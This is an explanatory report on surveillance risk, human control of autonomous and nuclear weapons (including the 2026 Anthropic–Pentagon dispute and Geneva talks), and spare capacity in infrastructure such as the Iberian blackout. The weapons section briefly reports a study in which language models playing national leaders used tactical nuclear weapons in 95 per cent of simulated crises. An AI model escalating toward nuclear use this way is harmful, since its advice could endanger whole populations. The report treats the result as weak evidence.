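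The surveillance state is also a danger, since whoever captured it could become almost impossible to remove. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe without the tags is 1 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over a century. With the tags it falls to 0.1 per cent a year, but the system might also become a permanent tyranny. If the risk of that is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one of the two disasters over the century is 45 per cent, so the tags look worth having to someone who thinks the two equally bad. If it is 1 per cent a year, the chance rises to 67 per cent, and the same person would be better off without the tags. Nobody knows the real risk of either disaster. The case for the tags would become much stronger if somebody discovered a cheap weapon of this kind, but by then there might be no time to build the system.

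Even if all four premises are true, Bostrom's argument supports complete enforcement of only the few laws against making weapons that could kill millions. It gives no reason to catch speeding drivers. But a camera worn round the neck also records everything else its wearer does. Software could in principle report people who build such weapons and delete the rest, but gay couples, dissidents and runaways would be safe only as long as nobody in power could change what the software reports.

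## Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch orders

Armed forces have guarded nuclear weapons that could kill millions of people since the 1950s, and nobody has yet set one off by accident or without orders. This is partly because armed forces made these weapons slower and harder to use, while they are trying to make most other weapons faster and easier to use.

Commanders generally want to hit targets sooner after finding them, destroy more with each strike, and spend less per strike. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy for his department. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory rule that slows the delivery of AI.

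In several recent conflicts, the time needed to review and authorise a strike has fallen from about a day to about 20 seconds, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. In Gaza an Israeli system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as potential targets, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each. At that rate one analyst working office hours could have got through the whole list in about five weeks. (The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants.)

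Few critics object to all automation. A ship may have only 30 seconds to stop a low-flying missile, and navies have long had guns that can fire at missiles without waiting for a sailor. Critics want a minimum of human thought before a weapon kills someone, however much faster the force could act without it. Armies will probably only just meet this constraint, so a rule that merely requires human approval may produce approvals that take 20 seconds.

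The Pentagon requires less human control over autonomous weapons than many critics would like. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the definitions in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but commanders can exercise that judgement when they decide to deploy the weapon, so nobody has to approve each target.

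### Always and never

Nuclear commanders want their weapons to always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The two aims conflict, because a lock that stops a thief may also stop a crew with a valid order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

The *two-person rule* forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without orders and a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act on a valid order. If they decide independently, requiring both cuts the risk of an unauthorised launch to 1 in a million but raises the chance that a valid order fails to about 1 in 50. The air force can tolerate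 this higher failure rate because crews in other bunkers can launch the same missiles.

An engineer could minimise a weighted sum of the two risks, but officials have disagreed badly about the weights. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and long-range missiles later got them too. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote that the air force kept the missile code at eight zeros for years so that it would never delay a launch. The air force denies this.

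The two-person rule restrains only the people who carry out orders. An American president can order a launch alone, and the officers below check only that the order is authentic. The air force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

Requiring a second signature would carry the least risk for a first strike, since no enemy missiles would be in the air and an hour's delay would matter little. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary should have to certify such an order as valid and the attorney general certify it as lawful. But the president can dismiss both of them, so their certification would slow an order more than it would restrain the president.

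### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were terrible. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system, but he later said he had been far from certain. The ground radars never picked up any missiles, and investigators eventually blamed the alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

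An example with invented numbers shows why it was useful to wait for the radars. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in a million, and that the satellites never miss an attack but give a false alarm on one night in 10,000. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is still only about 1 per cent. Suppose also that the radars give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and miss one attack in 100. If they confirm the satellites' signal, the chance of an attack rises to about 91 per cent, and if they show nothing, it falls to about 1 in 10,000. A missile from America took about half an hour to arrive, and the radars could detect it only during roughly the second half of its flight. A faster procedure would have forced the Soviet leaders to decide using the satellite alarm alone, when the chance of an attack in this example was only about 1 per cent.

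Petrov may not have prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that Soviet leaders would never have acted on data from a single system. But that procedure would also have depended on delay, because leaders would have had to wait for a second source.

Waiting is dangerous for a country whose missiles an enemy might destroy on the ground. Submarines largely remove this danger because they let a country retaliate days after an attack. Automation can sometimes buy time too. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s. If the leaders had switched it on in a crisis, and sensors then detected nuclear explosions while the high command fell silent, authority to launch would have passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. Leaders who knew that someone would retaliate after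 their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, but rejected it.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should have this control. Russia joined neither statement. These promises cover the decision to use the weapons, but AI could still filter the warnings and draft the options that a president sees. Vision of Humanity reports that in 2026 a researcher at King's College London had language models play the leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of them. The models faced no real consequences, so the result is weak evidence of how presidents behave, but it is a reason for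 presidents not to depend on such models for advice.

### Which objections outlast better machines

The most common objection to autonomous weapons is that they are unreliable. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* revisits his reasons. The software would have had to distinguish missiles from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of battle. Nobody could have tested it under realistic conditions beforehand, and programmers could not have repaired it during a war that lasted 30 to 90 minutes.

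Testing is hard even for simpler weapons. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone wrongly attacks in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an error, and the result holds only if the battle resembles the tests. Still, this objection weakens as machines improve, and they should be compared with people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they thought it was diving towards them, although their computer had correctly shown it climbing.

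Another objection is the lack of accountability. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that if an autonomous weapon massacred soldiers who were trying to surrender, there might be nobody whom a court could fairly punish. The programmer didn't intend it, the commander couldn't have predicted it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Greater accuracy would make such massacres rarer, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible when one happens.

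Better laws might provide someone to hold responsible. A state could make whoever activates a weapon answer for everything it does, although jailing an officer who took every reasonable precaution would be unjust. It could also compensate victims without finding anyone guilty. Human soldiers often escape punishment as well. American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, and the courts convicted one man, who spent about three years under house arrest. Better institutions might therefore resolve this objection, even though better machines would not.

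The objection from *dignity* applies even to a weapon that never makes mistakes. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in 2013 that a person should not die because an algorithm matched him to a profile, with nobody considering whether to spare him. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

But soldiers already die from shells fired at a map reference, without anyone considering them as individuals. Acting on the objection would also lead to more deaths if machines become more careful than people. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 60. Anyone who would still send the soldiers has to justify 40 additional deaths, and many of the civilians would presumably choose the machines. The objection seems strongest where acting on it would cause few additional deaths.

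Accidental escalation may get worse as machines improve. Suppose two armies' drones face each other across a border, and each side answers an attack with one that is 10% stronger. After 60 replies, the attacks are about 300 times as strong. If officers take an hour to approve each reply, their governments have two and a half days to telephone each other, but if machines reply every second, the governments have one minute. Even if each side has tested its own drones perfectly, it can't test them against the enemy's, which are secret. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game, run by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, although this was only one game.

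Better machines would not answer two of the objections, dignity and escalation, and these support different limits. Dignity is a reason to oppose machines that hunt people, but not those that shoot at unoccupied tanks. Escalation is a reason to oppose any automatic retaliation between states, even if the only targets are other machines. Neither gives much reason to remove anti-missile guns from ships. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accordingly wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest, as the Turkish news channel Anews reports.

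### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI supplier tried to set minimum limits on military use itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not see the Pentagon's queries, alter the model or shut it down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

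Anthropic had separate reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and to surveillance. It wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and offered to help the Pentagon improve it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. This objection weakens as AI improves, while the objection to surveillance, which concerned liberty, gets stronger. A person close to the company said that AI could combine large amounts of data into profiles that no law forbids but that violate the spirit of the constitution, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

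The Pentagon said it wanted to do neither of these things, so the argument was about who decides. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Soldiers also need to know that their software will work during an operation, and a Pentagon official said that Anthropic had suggested phoning the company whenever the military wanted an exception. Thayer (2026) stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions.

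On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude because it was essential to national security. He now declared the company a supply-chain risk, a category Congress had created and aimed at saboteurs, and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled these measures unlawful, though she said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no hearing first, and had no real evidence that it might sabotage anything.

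A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, whereas the one in Lin's case required an adversary. The judges held, two to one, that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. They also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike.

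Lin's injunction remains in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

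Neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill, and the dispute suggests that suppliers are poorly placed to decide it. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic, like General Xu in 1989, could refuse only its own participation. A refusal by every capable supplier would have been a real check, but it would also have given a few executives control over part of the country's defence policy, as Hegseth complained. Congress could set minimum requirements with much better authority. The defence secretary can change Directive 3000.09 as long as he notifies Congress within 30 days, and the Congressional Research Service lists writing the directive's requirements into law as one option.

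### Losing to a rival that doesn't hold back

Congress can bind the Pentagon but not the Chinese or Russian army. A country that keeps people in charge of every attack may lose a war to one that doesn't, and the winner will then set the rules for both. This objection to requiring human control is more serious than any objection about cost, because a defeated country can't keep the requirement in place.

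The war in Ukraine has strengthened the case for autonomous weapons. Both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which makes a drone useless if it needs permission to strike. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can continue an attack after losing their signals, and Russia has fielded munitions that find targets without an operator, according to Vision of Humanity. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that letting drones steer themselves over the last stretch could raise their success rate from 10 or 20 per cent to 70 or 80 per cent.

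A pilot who picks a target before the link to the drone fails has still made the choice. A country could let drones finish such attacks but forbid them to choose their own targets, and still keep much of the advantage of autonomy. Only the advantage it would lose counts against the limit.

A simple game shows when restraint can last. Two rival states each decide whether to keep the floor or automate fully. If both keep the floor, each gets a payoff of 0. If only one automates, it gains a military advantage v, the other loses v, and both suffer an expected harm c from accidental wars. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each suffers a larger expected harm d. A state therefore does better by automating against a restrained rival if v > c, and against an automated rival if v > d − c.

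| Case | Both hold back | Only you automate | Only your rival automates | Both automate | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large advantage (v = 5, c = 1, d = 3) | 0 | 4 | −6 | −3 | Both automate |
| Doubtful advantage (v = 0.5, c = 1, d = 3) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 | Both hold back |
| Large advantage, greater fear of accidents (v = 5, c = 6, d = 8) | 0 | −1 | −11 | −8 | Either |

When the advantage is large and accidents seem unlikely, each state does better by automating, whatever its rival does, so both end up at −3 although both would prefer 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the objection describes. When the military advantage is doubtful, each state does better by holding back, even if its rival automates. When the advantage is large but both sides fear accidents even more, each state wants to match its rival's choice, so restraint depends on each believing that the other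 will hold back.

Verification can rescue restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, because the states meet again every year. Suppose that a state that cheats gains 4 a year until its rival finds out, after which both automate for good and get −3. Suppose too that each values next year at 90 per cent of this one. If the rival would detect cheating after k years, holding back is better as long as

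4(1 − 0.9ᵏ) < 3 × 0.9ᵏ.

This holds for five years but not for six. The calculation also assumes that the cheated state survives to respond, so it fails if the advantage is large enough for the cheating state to win a war in the meantime.

Autonomous weapons are hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update can remove a drone's need for its pilot's permission to attack. Inspectors could examine the drone's records after an attack if the army that owned it were willing to hand them over.

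Promises not to automate nuclear launch orders are much easier to keep than promises about autonomous weapons. A country with missile submarines gains almost nothing by letting a machine give the order, and an accidental launch could lead to its own destruction, so it has good reason to leave the decision to humans whatever its rivals do. Countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike have less reason to do this, which makes their promises less reliable.

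The objection also tends to assume that a country considering restraint would do well in a race. Andreas Urbanski, whose argument Vision of Humanity summarises, thinks China currently has most of the capacity to mass-produce fighting machines. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States. America leads in the software that lets machines act alone, so it might win anyway. But a country that expects its rival to build more of these machines has a selfish reason to seek a mutual limit.

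None of this helps a state whose rival has already automated and will not stop. In the first row of the table, holding back alone leaves the state 3 worse off than automating. It can reasonably automate some weapons and still refuse to let machines target people, if it loses little by refusing. Anyone who thinks it should refuse however much it loses has to argue that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences.

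### Lasers and submarines

States have agreed to limits of this kind before. In 1995, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both been developing them. The Pentagon cancelled its main project that year, China stopped making its version some years later, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

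The ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors. It has probably held because the weapons had little military value, since goggles or fog can defeat a laser and a rifle disables a soldier more reliably. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they valued, which measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle enemy sensors.

In a 1936 protocol, the naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety. Germany signed, and abandoned the rule within months of the start of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine's main advantage is that nobody can see it, and a single gun on a merchant ship's deck could sink one that surfaced to rescue the crew. Navies that followed the rule therefore had to give up most of what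 made submarines useful. Better verification wouldn't have saved the rule, because everyone could already see when a navy broke it.

Autonomous weapons probably fall between these cases. A ban on all of them would resemble the submarine rule, at least for a country in Ukraine's position. A ban on machines that hunt individual people might be closer to the laser ban, as long as armies could still automate their defences against missiles and their attacks on vehicles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives another reason to doubt that autonomous weapons offer an advantage, because AI needs plentiful data and stable conditions and war provides neither. That argument has weakened over the last few years as armies have come to use AI widely to find targets.

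### Geneva, November 2026

In November 2026 the members of the same convention met for five days in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument. The experts had already agreed on what it might contain, and Anews reports that they will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the group's mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

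More than 95 countries supported a treaty, and in October 163 had backed a call in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate one. Supporters doubt that machines can distinguish civilians from combatants, want somebody to answer for unlawful deaths, and fear that criminals and armed groups will get the weapons too. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Opponents of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and are enough. Those laws do prohibit weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately, but the argument is less convincing about escalation, because two machines can start a war while attacking only lawful targets.

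The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was among the outcome's supporters and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Russia and Ukraine could each field several more generations of drones in the two years to 2028, and an army that has come to rely on a weapon will be harder to persuade to give it up.

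The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that all the others want. Its supporters could go to the General Assembly instead, or write a treaty on their own, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they were leaving it. They still recognised the harm mines do to civilians, but after Russia invaded Ukraine, they thought it was no longer safe to be the only side without them.

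## Spare capacity in infrastructure

Estonia lost most of its electrical connection to Finland on Christmas Day 2024, but there were no blackouts. Finnish police suspected that an oil tanker had dragged its anchor across Estlink 2, an undersea cable that was carrying 658 megawatts (MW) to Estonia at the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Baird Maritime's *Another undersea cable damaged* puts the remaining capacity between the two countries at 358 MW, down from 1,016 MW.

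Writers who object to optimising infrastructure give two arguments for keeping spare capacity, such as a second cable. The fragility argument is that a system tuned to expected conditions fails badly in unexpected ones. The control argument is that a single efficient network lets whoever runs it cut people off, even if it never breaks down. Both arguments often support keeping the same cable, but they lead to different conclusions about whether to optimise the network.

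### The loss of any one component

Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after it loses any one component. Suppose three equal lines can each carry 100 MW into a city. If they carry 240 MW in total, each carries 80 MW. When one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, so their protective switches disconnect them and the city loses power. The operator may therefore send only 200 MW, and a third of the capacity stands idle on almost every day of the year.

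Ten such lines could carry 900 MW and leave only a tenth idle, which is one reason why neighbouring countries connect their grids.

If each of three lines fails independently on one day in 100, a city that used all 300 MW would lose power on about 11 days a year. A city that kept a third of that capacity idle would lose power only when two lines failed on the same day, which would happen about once in nine years. Real failures are often not independent, though, because a storm or an anchor can damage two lines at once.

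Estonia had other sources of electricity besides the remaining cable. Its grid operator, Elering, said it would use the region's reserves until the end of the next day, in a statement quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency. The power company Enefit had plants ready that would have stayed idle without market demand for their electricity, according to ERR News' *EstLink 2 suspected fault location*. But the repair took months, and until then much of the spare capacity was no longer available as backup. Fingrid, the Finnish operator, warned that supplies would be tighter on very cold, calm days.

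### Six days at Suez

In *Against Optimization*, the political scientist Brian Klaas contrasts Estlink 2 with the Suez Canal, which the container ship *Ever Given* blocked for six days in March 2021. The canal carried 12 per cent of world trade, and Klaas cites an estimate that the blockage did $73 billion of damage. That figure is probably too high. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List estimated at the time that about $9.6 billion of goods passed through the canal each day, so the ship held up roughly $58 billion of goods, most of which arrived late but undamaged.

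Klaas also says the canal had no backup, but ships could still go round Africa, and some did, although this took a week or more longer. The damage therefore depended largely on how much stock the businesses awaiting the cargo held. A factory with a week's supply of parts could carry on, but one that expected each delivery within hours had to stop.

A company that holds less stock keeps all the savings on storage, but if it runs out, its customers and their customers bear part of the loss. So if each company holds the amount of stock that is cheapest for itself, the economy as a whole may have too little. Klaas describes simulations by Oxford researchers in which small delays spread through an entire network once everyone's buffers became thin enough.

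### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, used an imaginary forest to show how efficiency and fragility can arise together. A landowner plants trees on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. Her yield is the share of squares that still have trees afterwards. If she plants at random, the yield starts to fall once trees fill about 59 per cent of the squares, because most of the trees then form one connected mass. If she places each tree where it adds most to the expected yield, and leaves the right squares empty as firebreaks, the yield can exceed 90 per cent.

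The best positions for the firebreaks depend on where sparks usually land. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model exactly. Let p be the chance of a spark per hectare, s the area of a patch between firebreaks, and c a measure of what firebreaks cost. A spark burns one whole patch, and smaller patches need more firebreaks, so for each hectare the landowner minimises

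ps + c/√s,

which gives a patch size of s = (c/2p)^(2/3). If sparks are eight times rarer in the south than in the north, the southern patches should be four times as large.

Suppose the north and south are equal in area, and she makes the patches 5 hectares in the north and 20 in the south. The average fire then burns about 7 hectares. If she had spread the same length of firebreak evenly, every patch, and so every fire, would be about 9 hectares. But if the weather changes and the south starts to get eight times as many sparks as the north, the average fire in her optimised forest grows to 18 hectares, while in the evenly divided forest it would still be 9.

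Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimised tolerance* for this combination of high performance, resistance to the dangers a designer planned for, and extreme sensitivity to other dangers and to design flaws. For example, a single tree in a firebreak joins two patches of forest into one. They say the model does not realistically represent any specific system, but they see the same combination in power grids, which survive most disturbances but occasionally collapse after a trivial one.

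### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied failures that start inside a system, such as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve at the plant stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They concluded from other instruments that the reactor had too much water, and reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted.

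In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems with two features. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that the parts interact in ways neither designers nor operators foresee. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one failure leads to the next before anybody can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

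Spare capacity loosens the coupling between parts of a system, since a full tank or an idle power station gives people time to think. But Perrow warned that backup equipment adds parts, which can interact in new ways. If he is right, engineers can't make a complex system safe just by adding reserves and backup equipment.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply within about a minute and a half, leaving some 55 million people without power. The official investigators blamed high voltage. *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, by the American consultancy Grid Strategies, compares voltage to pressure in a network of water pipes. Voltage tends to rise when transmission lines carry little current. Operators lower it by connecting coils known as reactors, or by having power stations absorb reactive power, which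 is energy that flows back and forth without doing any work.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains how the collapse began with measures meant to prevent one. At 12.03, and again at 12.19, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to swing up and down. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, took the standard measures of reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some shunt reactors. These stopped the swings, but each also raised the voltage.

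At 12.32 wind and solar plants in Spain began to disconnect, many to protect their equipment from the high voltage. Each disconnection left the lines more lightly loaded and meant that the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. Automatic switches designed for electricity shortages then cut off customers, which raised the voltage further, although Bialek reports that blocking the switches would not have prevented the blackout. Perrow's theory fits these events well, since two safety measures interacted with a problem they were not designed for.

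The grid had enough power stations and lines at the time of the Iberian blackout. It also had enough inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, although many commentators blamed a lack of it. Red Eléctrica (2025) calculated that inertia was above the recommended level. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, describes the European investigators' finding that much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

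The grid lacked voltage control that could respond within seconds. The Government of Spain (2025) found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional power stations to provide it, but when one became unavailable the evening before the blackout, Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. Several of the others absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, without penalty. Wind and solar plants could have helped control voltage, as they do in Portugal, but Spain had not required them to.

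Spain did have one kind of spare capacity, in its shunt reactors. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, shows that only about 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was connected when the voltage began its final rise. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

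Lack of spare capacity was a cause of the Iberian blackout only in that fast voltage control was short. The shortage arose partly because some plants did not do what the rules required, and partly because some equipment stood idle throughout. The parties still disagree about who was to blame. The electricity companies' association said that Red Eléctrica had sufficient resources but chose to run too few conventional plants, according to Power Technology. Red Eléctrica blamed the plants and said after the final report that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both sides in April 2026.

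More cables to France might have reduced the early swings but probably would not have prevented the blackout. The Spanish government's report concluded that they would have made the swings rarer and milder. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that even twice as many cables would not have stopped the blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia.

The blackout also complicates the case for friction. UKERC points out that Red Eléctrica had already recognised that wind and solar plants should control voltage, and was waiting for its regulator to approve the change.

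### Reliability as a constraint

Engineers can reasonably reply to the fragility argument that optimisation can include a requirement for spare capacity. Every day grid operators look for the cheapest way to meet demand under the N−1 constraint, which requires that no single failure would overload anything. Bank regulators similarly make banks hold capital for bad years. *Efficiency*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives this as an example of an inefficiency worth having.

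They can calculate whether the constraint is worth its cost. Suppose that using the city's idle 100 MW would save £20 per megawatt-hour, or about £17.5 million a year, and that a blackout cuts off 300 MW for five hours, costing the city £10,000 for each megawatt-hour lost. Each blackout then costs £15 million, so the idle capacity is worth keeping if it prevents more than about 1.2 blackouts a year. If the lines fail as often as those in the earlier example, it prevents nearly 11 a year. If a line failed only once every ten years, it would be cheaper to use the full 300 MW and accept the occasional blackout.

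Newman and colleagues made the same reply for the forest. They changed the landowner's objective so that a large fire counted as worse than several small ones that burned the same area. This ruled out the loss of the whole forest, and the average yield fell only from 90.4 per cent to 90.0, or to 88.8 if she was extremely cautious. They note that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

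Designers can't write a constraint for a danger nobody has imagined, and no large European blackout before 2025 had started with high voltage. But they can allow for surprises by staying some way below the maximum yield, which Carlson and Doyle describe as common practice. Newman and colleagues expected their risk-averse forest design to also withstand sparks in unexpected places and faulty firebreaks better, because its largest patches were smaller, but they did not test this.

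The fragility argument therefore supports one of the weaker complaints from the start of this report, that a constraint was missing, but it is not a reason to stop optimising power grids. In Spain, some of the constraints existed but nobody enforced them. Bialek thinks the country focused on its renewable energy targets and paid too little attention to how the grid would have to change.

### The power to cut people off

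In February 2025, six weeks after Estlink 2 failed, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected their grids from Russia's and joined the continental European system, at a cost of about €1.6 billion. Their grids had run in step with Russia's since Soviet times, and engineers in Moscow controlled the frequency. S&P Global reported that the main purpose of the switch was energy security. The Russian connection was much larger than Estlink 2, worked well, and had probably helped to steady the Baltic grid when the cable failed. The three governments objected to it because Russia could interfere with their electricity whenever it chose, a power Pettit would call domination.

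The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Efficient networks tend to form around a few hubs. Connecting each of 11,000 banks directly to every other would take about 60 million links, but connecting them all to one hub takes only 11,000. A government with authority over the hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can refuse people access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

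SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has been used both to monitor payments and to cut banks off. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on the European Union's orders, and in 2022 it disconnected several Russian ones. Many people think these measures were justified, but they required the cooperation of far fewer people than a naval blockade does.

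Governments can use payment systems against individuals too. In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked emergency powers against truck drivers who were blocking the centre of Ottawa. Banks froze about 280 accounts without a court order and released most of them within days. A federal judge ruled in 2024, long after the protest had ended, that the government had acted unreasonably. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who had helped authorise an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. He told the newspaper *Le Monde* that he could no longer use most bank cards, even in Europe, because American companies run the card networks.

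Better engineering does not answer the control argument, because a payment network, like the reformed secret police, becomes more dangerous as it gets better at its job. If a network never failed, made no mistakes and charged nothing, everyone would use it, shops would stop accepting cash, and losing access would be a much heavier punishment than it is today. The control argument therefore comes closer to supporting the strong claim that no single objective should govern the system.

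This case still falls short of the strong claim, because a payment network, unlike a secret police, does a great deal of good, and a constraint could remove much of the danger. A law might forbid banks to freeze an account for more than a day without a judge's order, or forbid any one company to handle all payments. Engineers could then make each network as fast and cheap as they liked. But such a law governs control of the network rather than its performance, so it needs a court or a rival that the people in control can't simply overrule.

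### A coil of cable

Designers sometimes build a limit into the equipment. Ohm and Frankle call a design *desirably inefficient* if it looks wasteful for the basic task but serves some further value, such as fairness. Their main example is the US stock exchange IEX. Every order sent to IEX passes through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a shoebox-sized box, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second).

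The delay protects slower investors. Suppose an investor has offered shares on IEX at the market price of $10.00, and the price on another exchange rises to $10.02. Without the delay, a trader with a faster connection could buy the shares for $10.00 before IEX received the new price. The coil delays the trader's order but not the prices IEX receives from other exchanges, so IEX can raise the investor's price to $10.02 before the order arrives. High-frequency traders argue that IEX is being unfair.

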